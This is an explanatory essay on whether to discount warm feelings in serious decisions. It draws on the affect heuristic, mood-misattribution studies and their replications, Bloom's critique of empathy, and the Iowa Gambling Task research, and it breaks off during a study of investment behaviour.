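# Discounting warm feelings in high-stakes decisions

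## What does it mean to discount a feeling?

Discounting a feeling means deliberately giving it less weight in a decision than it would otherwise have. People do this, or urge others to, when a serious choice involves warmth, sympathy or trust: a juror pities the defendant, or an employer immediately likes one candidate. The advice reflects an old suspicion in much Western thought that emotion threatens reason, though David Hume argued in 1738 that reason ought to serve the passions (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014, *Emotion and Decision Making*). Decision psychology, moral philosophy and law now all address the subject.

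Suppose an acquaintance asks a woman to put her £60,000 in savings into a small catering business that they would run together. She has met him four times and likes him. He is funny, he remembers to ask after her mother, and she leaves each meeting in better spirits. She has read his business plan but does not yet know whether he is honest, and she has to decide what to make of her liking for him.

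### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is psychologists' broadest term for feelings of liking or disliking, from faint warmth to strong emotion. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person experiences as a feeling. Warm feelings are positive affect directed at a person, a cause or an option.

An emotion is about something, rises quickly and soon passes, while a mood is milder, lasts longer and need not be about anything. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, notes that ordinary speech reflects this difference: people are angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood. The investor's liking is about something, like an emotion, but it is mild and has lasted for weeks, like a mood. Its cause matters much more than which word fits it.

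Integral affect is a feeling caused by the thing being judged, while incidental affect has some other cause but is present during the judgement. Lerner and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between investments, whose fear of losing the money is integral and whose fear about giving a speech is incidental. This distinction differs from the one between emotion and mood, since the fear about the speech is an emotion but has nothing to do with the investments.

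The two kinds of feeling often occur together. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a person walking through a park on a warm day, eating a favourite ice cream, when a charity worker shows them a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation. Some of what the person then feels comes from Rokia and some from the sunshine, and they can't tell from the feeling itself how much comes from each. Similarly, if the investor has met her acquaintance only over long lunches on a terrace in June, her warmth comes partly from the acquaintance and partly from the setting.

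Integral feelings can mislead, as incidental ones can. Lerner and colleagues give the case of a traveller who is afraid to fly and drives instead, although driving the same distance carries a much higher risk of death. The traveller's fear is wholly integral. Pham (2007), in *Emotion and Rationality*, counts a feeling as integral even when the features that elicit it are only imagined, so warmth towards a partner for candour he lacks would qualify. Schwarz claims only that integral feelings give people valid information about their own responses. If seeing Susan makes Tom feel good, Tom may be wise to consider the feeling in "(some)" judgements of Susan. The qualification matters because Tom's pleasure is good evidence that he enjoys Susan's company but may be poor evidence that she pays her debts.

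### A sign, or a part of the outcome

The investor's liking for the man can therefore bear on her decision in two ways. It may be evidence that he is honest. It may also concern part of the outcome, since she will spend her working week beside him if she signs, and she may or may not enjoy that.

*The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008) distinguishes expected emotions from immediate ones. In its example, Laura is deciding whether to buy a stock and can foresee the disappointment she would feel if the price fell. That disappointment is an expected emotion, a thought about a later feeling, and it belongs among the consequences she is choosing between. She may also feel fear now, which is an immediate emotion. Standard economics can easily account for expected emotions. A person may rank an Italian dinner above a French one simply because they expect to be happier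 with it.

Strictly speaking, the warmth the investor feels today is not part of the outcome. It is a small sample from which she forecasts the pleasure of the working years, which is part of the outcome. Such forecasts can be wrong. Rick and Loewenstein describe a study in which Gilbert and colleagues asked subway passengers how much they would regret missing a train by one minute or by five. The passengers expected to regret the near miss more. But among people who had just missed a train, those told they had missed it by one minute felt no more regret than those told five.

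Discounting means something different in each role. Discounting her liking as a sign means claiming that it is a weaker guide to honesty than it seems. Discounting it as part of the outcome means claiming that her enjoyment should count for little. If she is investing her own savings, it is hard to see why it should. Someone who accepts £3,000 a year less to work with a person they like has made no mistake. If she is a trustee investing a nephew's inheritance in the business, her pleasure in the man's company should count for nothing, but her liking is still as good or bad a sign of his honesty as before.

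The problem arises when the weight a feeling deserves in one role carries over to the other, so that the pleasure of his company raises her estimate of his honesty by more than the evidence warrants. Some evidence suggests that people separate the two roles without being prompted. *The Logic of Feeling* (Pham, 2004) reports that mood influenced people more when they assessed a film for an evening out than when they assessed the same film as material for a school project. A feeling is more directly relevant to whether one will enjoy the film than to whether it suits the project.

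### Less weight, no weight, weight against

When a feeling serves as evidence, we can calculate how much it should count. Suppose, with invented figures, that the investor would warm to 80% of honest partners and 40% of dishonest ones, and that before the first lunch she thought this man as likely to be honest as not. Out of 100 such men, 50 are honest and she warms to 40 of them. She also warms to 20 of the 50 dishonest men. Of the 60 men she likes, 40 are honest, so liking this man should raise her estimate of the chance that he is honest from 50% to 67%.

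The likelihood ratio gives the same result faster. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, here 80% divided by 40%, or 2. The rule for using it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Her liking doubles the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is 67%. If she had started at 90%, or 9 to 1, the same liking would have raised the odds to 18 to 1, about 95%.

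A lack of warmth is also evidence. On these figures, she fails to warm to 20% of honest partners and 60% of dishonest ones, a ratio of one third, so if she feels no warmth, her estimate that the partner is honest should fall from 50% to 25%. If she ignored her feelings, she would lose this warning as well as the encouragement.

People use "discounting" to mean three different things. Giving her liking for him less weight means treating its likelihood ratio as closer to 1. Giving it no weight means treating the ratio as exactly 1, which leaves her estimate at 50%. Counting it as evidence against him ("I like him, so I should be suspicious") means using a ratio below 1.

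| What she does with her liking | Ratio she uses | Her estimate that he is honest | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it as proof | unlimited | 100% | 33 too high |
| Trusts it heavily | 8 | 89% | 22 too high |
| Weighs it correctly | 2 | 67% | none |
| Gives it too little weight | 1.5 | 60% | 7 too low |
| Gives it no weight | 1 | 50% | 17 too low |
| Counts it against him | ½ | 33% | 33 too low |

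Giving the feeling less weight helps her only if she currently gives it too much. If she has been acting as though the ratio were 8, she is right to cut it to 2. If she is already at 1.5, discounting more takes her further from the truth. "Discount your feelings" is therefore incomplete advice for anyone who does not know how much weight they already give those feelings.

She is right to give her liking no weight, however strong it is, when the true ratio is 1. This would be the case if, for example, she warmed to 60% of honest partners and 60% of dishonest ones.

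Counting the liking against him does the most damage when it is a mistake. If the true likelihood ratio is 2 and she treats it as one half, her estimate ends up 33 points too low. Taking the liking as proof, the worst error her precaution could have prevented, would have left her equally far off, at 33 points too high.

Suspicion would sometimes be right. If she would warm to 60% of honest partners and 90% of practised swindlers, and the choice lay between those two, the ratio would be two thirds and her liking should lower her estimate that the partner is honest from 50% to 40%. But that is a specific claim about how swindlers behave, and the general unreliability of feelings is not enough to support it. A maxim from the rationality forum LessWrong, *reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, means that one cannot reach the truth simply by negating the conclusions of bad reasoning.

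Suppose that good weather and good food on the terrace in June make her warm to half of the people she would otherwise have felt cool towards, honest or not. She now likes 90% of honest partners and 70% of dishonest ones. The ratio of these rates falls from 2 to about 1.3, and her liking a partner justifies a 56% estimate that the partner is honest. A stronger incidental influence would push the ratio closer to 1, but never below 1 if it affected her feelings about honest and dishonest partners in the same way. Discovering an incidental cause is therefore a reason to give a feeling less weight, or in the extreme case none.

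Philosophers make the same distinction between two kinds of defeater. A defeater is something that undermines the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a factory visitor who sees widgets that look red and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. This is an undercutting defeater because it removes the visitor's reason to think the widgets are red without giving a reason to think they are another colour. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, as when someone thinks they see a sheep in a field and the field's owner says there are no sheep in it. The sunny terrace undercuts the investor's liking, while a former partner's account of missing money would rebut the belief that the liking supported.

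Undercutting can also be reversed. In a variant with blue lamps, the visitor carries a widget into ordinary light, sees that it is still blue, and has the reason back. The investor can try something similar by meeting the man on a rainy Monday to go through the accounts.

How much the liking matters also depends on what other evidence she has. Pham (2004), drawing on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, argues that the worth of feelings as a guide to value depends on how closely they track true value across the things being judged, and on how closely the available alternatives track it. If audited accounts had a likelihood ratio of 5, they alone would raise her estimate from 50% to 83%, and the liking would then raise it to 91%. That last step assumes that the two are independent. If she likes him partly because the accounts look good, multiplying the ratios counts the accounts twice.

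### The weight a feeling has by default

To discount a feeling is to give it less weight than it would otherwise have, so one needs some idea of how much weight it would otherwise have. The best-known account is feelings-as-information theory, which Schwarz and the psychologist Gerald Clore developed from their 1983 experiments on mood and life satisfaction. It holds that people making a judgement ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and take the answer as a judgement of the thing itself.

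The theory treats this as an inference, though often a hasty one. An earlier model, which Clore had helped to build, held that people come to like whatever they associate with reward. Clore later wondered why, then, we "don't all end up falling in love with the paymaster". In the later theory, people give a feeling more weight the more informative it seems. They notice their feelings more readily than the causes, so by default they assume a feeling is about whatever has their attention. They give it less weight when they trace it to something else, and more when they have it despite conditions that work against it. An investor who warmed to a man during a cold and miserable meeting would therefore take her liking more seriously.

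Schwarz also calls the drop in weight "discounting", but uses the word more broadly. People can discount a feeling in this sense without deciding to be careful, and they can do it for a mistaken reason. If a friend persuades the investor that the wine at lunch fully explains her feeling, she may dismiss a sound impression.

In this theory, the meaning of a feeling also depends on the question a person is using it to answer. Readers who feel cheerful while reading a story meant to be sad may conclude that it is a poor sad story. The investor runs a related risk because she wants to know whether the man is honest but relies on a feeling that mostly reflects whether she enjoys his company.

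According to Schwarz, people who distrust a feeling turn to other information if they have any. If they have none, they guess how much to adjust their judgement and usually overshoot into a bias in the opposite direction. After four lunches and a business plan, the investor has very little other information, so she may overcorrect.

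## Why distrust feelings in serious decisions?

The case for discounting warm feelings rests on four claims. People use a single feeling to answer several different questions. They carry feelings into a decision from other parts of their lives. Their feelings respond poorly to numbers and to distance. Other people can deliberately produce feelings in them.

### One feeling, several questions

The investor has to judge, among other things, how much the catering business could earn and how likely it is to fail. She can't work out either from how much she likes her acquaintance, but that liking may affect both judgments. Psychologists call judging risks and benefits by how good or bad something feels the affect heuristic. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, propose that people consult a pool of good and bad associations with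 the thing because this takes much less effort than weighing pros and cons.

Their evidence comes from judgements of technology. They argue that risk and benefit tend to go together in the world, because societies ban things that are both dangerous and useless. In people's minds the two tend to go in opposite directions, so that someone who thinks vaccines very useful usually thinks them very safe. To see whether feeling explains this, the researchers asked 54 students in Australia to rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Some students took as long as they liked, and others had 5.2 seconds per item, which left little time for anything but a gut reaction. The average correlation between an item's risk ratings and its benefit ratings was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one rating always falls in step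 as the other rises, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

A second experiment tested the idea more directly. Students in Oregon read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each covering only risks or only benefits. After reading about the good safety record of nuclear plants, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage had not mentioned its usefulness. Similarly, after reading only about nuclear power's benefits, students judged it less risky.

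Individual students were less consistent than the averages. The passages shifted the intended judgement in only about half of all cases. In those cases, the other judgement moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

The average results have replicated well. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that a technology was very useful lowered ratings of its risk by 0.62 points, and reading that it was dangerous lowered ratings of its benefits by 1.01 points. However, reading that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier.

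It is hard to show that people misjudge technologies, because the true risks and benefits are open to dispute. Finance has a clearer standard. Investors pay extra for safe assets, which lowers the return on them, so higher risk should go with higher expected return. In a study from 2000, Yoav Ganzach asked financial analysts to judge both. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's summary in the essay *The Affect Heuristic*, the analysts followed this rule for familiar stocks, but tended to treat unfamiliar ones as simply good or bad, and expected high returns to go with low risk. The catering business is similarly unfamiliar to the investor. If she thinks it is both safer and more profitable than other small businesses, she should suspect that her liking for the man produced both beliefs.

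One good reply is that the experiments do not establish that feelings cause people's answers. Efendic and colleagues point out that a more cognitive explanation would fit their results equally well. For instance, people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and answer accordingly.

The other reply is that Ganzach's analysts judged risk and return separately when they knew the stocks. This suggests that people can avoid merging the two judgements by learning more about what they are judging. If the investor only gives her liking less weight, she still doesn't know how often small caterers fail. She would do better to look up the failure rate and estimate the profits separately before asking how she feels about the man.

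Letting feelings influence a decision may sometimes be reasonable. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Howard Kunreuther on insuring an antique clock during shipping. The policy paid $100 if the clock was lost, yet people would pay more than twice as much for the same coverage when the clock was a childhood gift from their grandparents. Yudkowsky concedes that they could say they were buying consolation. In that case the feeling concerns part of the outcome, so it can reasonably affect the price.

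### Feelings from elsewhere

If feelings caused by one thing affect judgements of another, a person may misjudge something even after asking the right question about it. The classic evidence is a pair of experiments that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In the first, 61 undergraduates wrote a vivid description of a happy or sad event in their lives, then said how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. Those who had described a sad event reported less satisfaction.

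In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore describe having students rate their lives in a small, dark, soundproofed room built for hearing experiments on monkeys. They told some students that the room had left earlier participants feeling tense and depressed. When students could blame their sadness on the room, it no longer lowered their ratings.

In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days. *Subjective wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016) reports that students who had heard no mention of the weather rated their lives at 6.57 out of 10 on average when it was sunny and 4.86 when it was raining. The gap disappeared if the interviewer, pretending to call from out of town, first asked about the weather.

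In both experiments, the reminder changed the answers only of people in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore suggest that people look for the causes of unpleasant feelings more than of pleasant ones. If so, people are less likely to notice when a warm feeling has nothing to do with the decision. An investor enjoying a long lunch on a terrace has no reason to wonder why she feels so good, and pointing to the sunshine might not help. Another possible explanation is that good moods had not raised anyone's ratings, so there was no effect for the reminder to remove. Simonsohn (2015) notes in *Rain & Happiness* that the gap in the weather study came from lower ratings on rainy days, not higher ones on sunny days.

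Later researchers have found much smaller effects of mood on reported life satisfaction. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that the published studies averaged 11 people per group, enough to detect only very large effects. Yap and colleagues ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large. The original studies typically reported effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the replications found an effect of about 0.15. That is roughly a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in the 1983 weather study.

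The evidence for the weather effect is even weaker. Lucas and a colleague examined answers from almost a million Americans and found no sign that the weather systematically changed how satisfied they were. Feddersen and colleagues did detect an effect of sunshine in nine years of an Australian household survey, but Simonsohn describes its size as basically zero. Simonsohn also notes that the original 1.7-point effect is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it. Rain would have to affect satisfaction through mood, and it hardly affects mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of 1,233 Germans that found very small links between weather and bad feelings, and none with good ones.

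Schwarz replied to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about people who mistake the cause of their mood, and that the large surveys did not measure mood. This is a fair defence of the theory, and Simonsohn agrees that the failed replications do not refute it. But the defence does not apply to Yap's nine studies, which examined mood itself.

Feelings from an unrelated source do sometimes affect people's judgments in large samples. The economist Angus Deaton found that people in a Gallup survey rated their lives moderately lower if the interviewer had just asked them about politics. Adding one question in between to turn their attention back to their own lives removed the effect.

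How much the investor should worry about the terrace depends on how strongly it affected her feelings. If it warmed her to half of the people she would otherwise have felt cool towards, as supposed earlier, her estimate of the chance that the man is honest should fall from 67% to 56%. If it warmed her to only 5% of them, the estimate should fall only to 65%, which is hardly worth correcting for.

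The effect of stray feelings on her judgement may be larger than in the replications, because she is judging something harder than her own life. Feddersen and colleagues found that the weather affected answers to a broad question about life satisfaction, but had almost no effect on answers to nine narrower ones about matters such as job, home and health. The effect also faded as people became used to the survey. Stray feelings may therefore have more influence when a judgement is vague and unfamiliar, like her judgement of a man she has met four times.

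The effects of feelings can also vary in direction. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a study in which people who had sat in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly but their own housing less highly, apparently because their homes looked worse by comparison. An investor who knows she is in a good mood therefore still does not know which way to adjust.

### Numbers and distance

Even a feeling with the right cause can be too strong or too weak. Yudkowsky's essay describes an experiment in which Slovic and colleagues asked people how strongly they would support buying safety equipment for an airport, on a scale from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives and 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives, or 147. People have no clear feeling about whether 150 is a lot, but 98% sounds nearly perfect. In an experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people judged a disease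 that kills 1,286 people in every 10,000 to be more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of those who catch it, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

The psychologist Paul Bloom bases a moral argument on this weakness in *Against Empathy*, which Farnam Street's *Making Compassionate Decisions* quotes at length. Bloom argues against emotional empathy, which means feeling some of what another person feels. Understanding that someone is in pain without sharing the pain is a different ability, which he considers useful but morally neutral. Compassion, in turn, means caring about people without mirroring their feelings. Bloom calls emotional empathy "morally corrosive" and advises people facing a moral decision to stop trying to feel another person's pain.

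One argument is that empathy works like a spotlight, picking out only particular people. Anyone can be concerned about millions of malaria victims, but nobody can feel the pain of them all. Empathy therefore does not grow with the number of people affected, and people relying on it overlook harm that is delayed or spread thinly. This is one explanation for why people reportedly give more to a single named child than to many anonymous ones.

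People also empathise only with those they focus on, and they do so more easily with people who are near, similar to themselves or attractive. Bloom gives the example of a white American who believes that black and white people matter equally but finds it much easier to feel for a white person in trouble. He argues that empathy in this respect distorts moral judgement much as prejudice does. It can also lead people to take sides and then to justify cruelty towards the other side.

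Bloom adds that people can act well without empathy. In an example from the Chinese philosopher Mencius, someone who passes a child drowning in shallow water will wade in without first imagining the child's terror or the parents' grief. Bloom thinks people should rely on reason and weigh costs and benefits, motivated by a calmer compassion.

Defenders of empathy reply that it has also extended moral concern to people whom others had ignored. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen defines evil as "empathy erosion". Steven Pinker has suggested that the printing press and the spread of reading increased empathy during the Enlightenment, because people who read accounts of disembowelment and mutilation began to question whether anyone should be punished that way. On this view, people can direct their empathy towards strangers, and reading is one way to do so.

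According to this reply, the example of the drowning child has a gap, because everyone already agrees that the child counts. A cost-benefit calculation can include only the people someone has thought to include, and Bloom accepts that empathy can make people care about a slave or a prisoner in solitary confinement. Pinker's suggestion is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because the books that aroused empathy also told readers facts they had not known. Pinker also does not regard moral feeling as reliably benign. Bloom quotes his view that people acting on moral conviction have killed more than people acting from greed or conquest.

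Bloom's argument is also narrower than his book's title suggests. Farnam Street reports that he uses Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki's description of compassion as "feelings of warmth, concern and care for the other". Most of the warm feelings a juror, donor or investor might want to discount are closer to this than to shared pain, and Bloom wants to keep them. But he also says that our preference for people close to us affects whom we like and care for, as well as whom we empathise with, so warmth without shared pain would have much the same bias.

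The argument against relying on warm feelings is strongest for decisions about how much help to give and to whom. A donor's sympathy for one sick child is a good reason to think the child's suffering matters, but a poor guide to whether £1,000 would do more good for that child or for fifty others the donor has never seen.

### Feelings made to order

The feelings considered so far mislead by accident, but people also deliberately create misleading feelings in others. *The Affect Heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment in which researchers flashed a smiling face, too briefly for anyone to notice, before showing a neutral image. People came to like the image because of the smile rather than anything about the image itself, and they still liked it after the researchers tried pairing it with a frown.

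Advocates usually work more openly, by choosing what to show. Suppose a hospital charity sends donors one patient's story. If its treatment works well, one patient in ten (an invented figure, like the next) has a story that would move a stranger to tears. If it works badly, one in a hundred does, through luck. If the patient was chosen at random, a donor who is moved to tears has strong evidence that the treatment works well, with a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 1%, or 10.

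But the charity chooses the patient, and it needs only one good story. If a share *p* of patients have moving stories, the chance of finding at least one among *n* patients is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 100 patients, this comes to almost 100% for the good treatment and 63% for the bad one, a ratio of about 1.6. The table shows what a moved donor should conclude if they had previously thought the treatment was equally likely to work well or badly.

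| Patients the charity can choose from | Chance of a moving story if the treatment works well | Chance if it works badly | Likelihood ratio | Donor's estimate that it works well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

A large charity can nearly always find a moving story, so a donor learns almost nothing about its work from receiving one. Being moved to tears should therefore not change the donor's estimate of how good that work is.

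Donors should not lower their estimate of a charity because its story moved them. As the number of patients grows, a charity with a bad treatment becomes almost as likely to have a moving story as one with a good treatment. It never becomes more likely, because a good treatment always produces at least as many moving stories to choose from. The feeling would count against the charity only if bad charities sent moving stories more often than good ones. That could happen if the best charities refused on principle to use them, but a donor would need evidence that they do. A donor can make the feeling informative again by asking about the charity's ten most recent patients instead of its favourite one.

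*Handling Emotional Appeals*, an essay on LessWrong, gives one sound argument for distrusting feelings and one unsound one. The sound argument is that the strength of an emotional appeal does not correlate with the truth of what it urges people to believe, which is a reason to ignore the feeling. The essay then argues that, because politics and several industries produce such appeals in bulk, an emotional appeal is "a strong indicator against rational argument", which would be a reason to count the feeling against the cause. This may be true of the average appeal, but that is because of who sends most of them. A donor who already knows that an appeal comes from a particular hospital charity learns nothing more from the fact that its letter is moving, and should judge the charity by its record.

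The essay is more useful on the cost of rejecting every emotive message. Its author tunes out emotive religious talk, political speeches and enthusiastic crowds, and suspects that many readers do the same. This habit protects people from manipulation, but they also miss "worthwhile rallying cries" and have only the motivation they can muster alone. The author thinks this may help explain why members of the forum cooperate badly and get little done. The essay offers no data for this, and the author calls part of the explanation a "just-so story".

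The author proposes noticing the emotional appeal, setting it aside while checking the evidence, and then letting it have its effect if the case is sound and its aim is good. The author is not sure that people can do this, since it requires them to postpone being moved. But the order is right, because a feeling that is useless as evidence may still be a useful motive. A donor who has checked that the hospital's treatment works can reread the patient's story before deciding whether to give.

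## Do people decide better without feelings?

Particular feelings mislead people, but people who felt less might not decide better, because they might lose something that reasoning depends on. Neurologists have studied this in patients whose brain damage weakened their emotions. Psychologists have studied a milder case by having healthy people choose based on reasons they can state instead of what they like.

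### Damasio's patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio drew his view of emotion from patients such as EVR. After a brain tumour, EVR lost tissue on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. His memory and general intelligence were intact, and he solved invented social problems and ethical dilemmas as well as healthy people did. But in his own life he could not plan ahead, and he tended to choose unsuitable friends, activities and business partners. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that EVR and similar patients also had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings. Damasio suspected that this loss of feeling caused their bad decisions.

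Damasio's somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis, set out at length in the 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, explains how feelings could help people decide. When a choice turns out well or badly, the person reacts emotionally, and the reaction includes changes in the body. The brain links that reaction to that kind of option. When a similar option comes up later, the brain reproduces the bodily state, or a simulation of it, before the person decides. A bad feeling works as an alarm and a good one as an incentive. The person can then drop the unpromising options quickly and think hard about the rest.

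These markers can work without the person noticing them. A person who lacked them would have to calculate the costs and benefits of every option, which is impossible in a complicated situation. Damasio therefore expected such a person either to put off deciding or to pick something other people would reject at once.

If Damasio is right, the investor's liking for her acquaintance may reflect what she learned from people who resembled him, in which case it would be a mistake to treat it as noise. But its value would depend on how those people behaved and whether she ever found out.

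### The Iowa Gambling Task

EVR did well on standard laboratory tests, so the Iowa team needed a test that he would fail as he did in life. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced a card game they had designed to do this. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and four decks that look identical. On each turn, the player takes a card from any deck and wins some money, but some cards also carry a penalty. The aim is to make as much money as possible. The player doesn't know that the game ends after 100 cards.

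| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in each ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card but lose money over time. The researchers thought that players could not calculate the totals while playing, so they would have to develop a sense of which decks were good.

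The 44 healthy adults tried all four decks, returned to A and B for a while, then moved to C and D. Nine patients with damage in other parts of the brain played just as well. The six patients with ventromedial damage, including EVR, began like everyone else but kept going back to A and B. After a big loss they avoided that deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, and then returned to it. EVR played three more times over the following months and did not improve, whereas healthy people got better with practice.

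The patients might have been greedy, or indifferent to losing. To test this, the team built a version in which the better decks had large immediate penalties and even larger rewards later. The patients did badly at this version too, because the immediate penalties put them off. Bechara and colleagues concluded that their patients responded to immediate consequences, good or bad, and not to later ones.

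The team then looked for the markers by measuring how well players' skin conducted electricity, which increases when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. After playing for a while, healthy players sweated more just before they took a card from A or B. The patients reacted to wins and losses but showed no such response before taking a card.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the Iowa group regularly interrupted the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was happening. The healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing bad ones, before they could say which decks were which. Three of them never worked out the game but still played normally. Three of the patients did work it out but kept choosing badly.

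This last result is the strongest reason to worry about suppressing feelings. Those patients had a working intellect and knew which decks would lose them money, but they still chose them. If missing emotion was the cause, someone who ignored all feeling would not become more rational, and might stop acting on what they knew.

### What the players knew

The Iowa researchers had asked players only broad questions, such as what they knew and how they felt about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such questions miss much of what people know. They had 20 students rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. The students answered after 20 cards and then after every ten more.

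At every check, most students picked out one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Those who chose well could nearly always give estimates of wins and losses that justified their choice. The students' answers were better than their play. Another 20 students, who heard the original broad questions, gave the same results as in Iowa, so the detailed questions had probably uncovered knowledge that the broad ones missed. Players may therefore sweat before choosing a bad deck because they already know it is bad, in which case the sweating need not guide their choice.

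Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis is about emotion, not lack of awareness. In their view, feelings help people act on what they know, whether or not they know it consciously. They also asked why, if understanding causes sweating, the patients who had understood the game did not sweat. Maia and McClelland answered that the brain damage could have cut the connections from knowledge to both action and the bodily response.

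Dunn and colleagues regard the Iowa reply as a retreat that makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other theories. They also describe an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the largest wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing them. Sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake on a card rather than whether the deck is bad. Damasio's group suggested that sweating could mark good options as well as bad ones, but then the player would need another signal to tell them apart.

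### Unlearning a first impression

Another possible explanation for the patients' trouble is the order of the cards. According to *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, the first eight cards of deck B have no penalty, and the ninth costs $1,250. A player who takes those eight cards wins $800, twice as much as from the first eight cards of deck D, so preferring deck B at that point is sensible. Playing well requires giving up this preference when the evidence changes, which patients with ventromedial damage may find especially difficult.

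Several experiments support this explanation. In one that Maia and McClelland describe, patients learned to touch one pattern on a screen for points and to leave another alone. The researchers then swapped the patterns' roles. The patients could say that the rule had changed, but they kept following the old one. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, concluded that this difficulty largely explains how such patients play the Iowa game. When the two researchers rearranged the decks so that A and B no longer looked best at the start, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

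The Iowa team replies that people need a "stop" signal to abandon a choice that used to pay, and that this signal is an emotion. They add that their patients do leave a bad deck right after a loss but later return to it. Dunn and colleagues doubt that the stop signal is emotional, because learning to reverse a choice does not require an intact amygdala, a brain region important for emotion.

The two explanations have nearly opposite implications for warm feelings. The patients felt too little if Damasio is right, but if Fellows and Farah are right, they held on to a liking they had formed while things were going well. The investor's four pleasant lunches resemble the first eight cards of deck B, since she has had only good experiences so far and has not yet risked anything. Her liking is reasonable on that evidence, but the danger is that she will keep it after the first missing invoice.

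Other evidence also weakens the claim that people need bodily signals to choose well. Dunn and colleagues note that patients with pure autonomic failure, which abolishes many of the body's automatic responses, played the Iowa game better than healthy people. Patients with spinal injuries at the neck, who receive much less feedback from their bodies, played normally. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that other bodily signals remained or that the brain simulated the missing ones, but this reply would fit almost any result, which makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. About 20% of healthy adults also choose more from the bad decks than the good ones, presumably without EVR's difficulties in daily life.

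The link between sweating and good play is modest. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between players' anticipatory responses and their performance, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in players' performance. The difference in response between good and bad decks was even smaller, and the researchers suspected that studies with no effect had often gone unpublished. More recently, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several tests that did not support the hypothesis.

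Most of these studies may also have tested the wrong thing. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, point out that researchers usually average each player's 100 responses into one number and then compare players. A link found this way could mean only that people who pay more attention both sweat more and play better. Damasio claims that a feeling before a particular choice affects that choice, and testing this requires comparing each player's choices with one another.

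### When impaired emotion paid

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), by a team that included Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara and Damasio, showed that the same kind of brain damage can be an advantage. Each participant received $20 of play money, which they could later exchange for a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds, they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50. A bet was worth $1.25 on average, so it always made sense to bet. Someone who bet in every round had only about a 13% chance of ending up with less than the original $20.

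The researchers compared 19 healthy people with 15 patients who had damage in brain areas important for emotion and seven who had brain damage elsewhere. The patients with impaired emotion bet in 83.7% of rounds and ended with $25.70 on average. Healthy people bet in 57.6% of rounds and ended with $22.80. The other patients bet in 60.7% and ended with $20.07.

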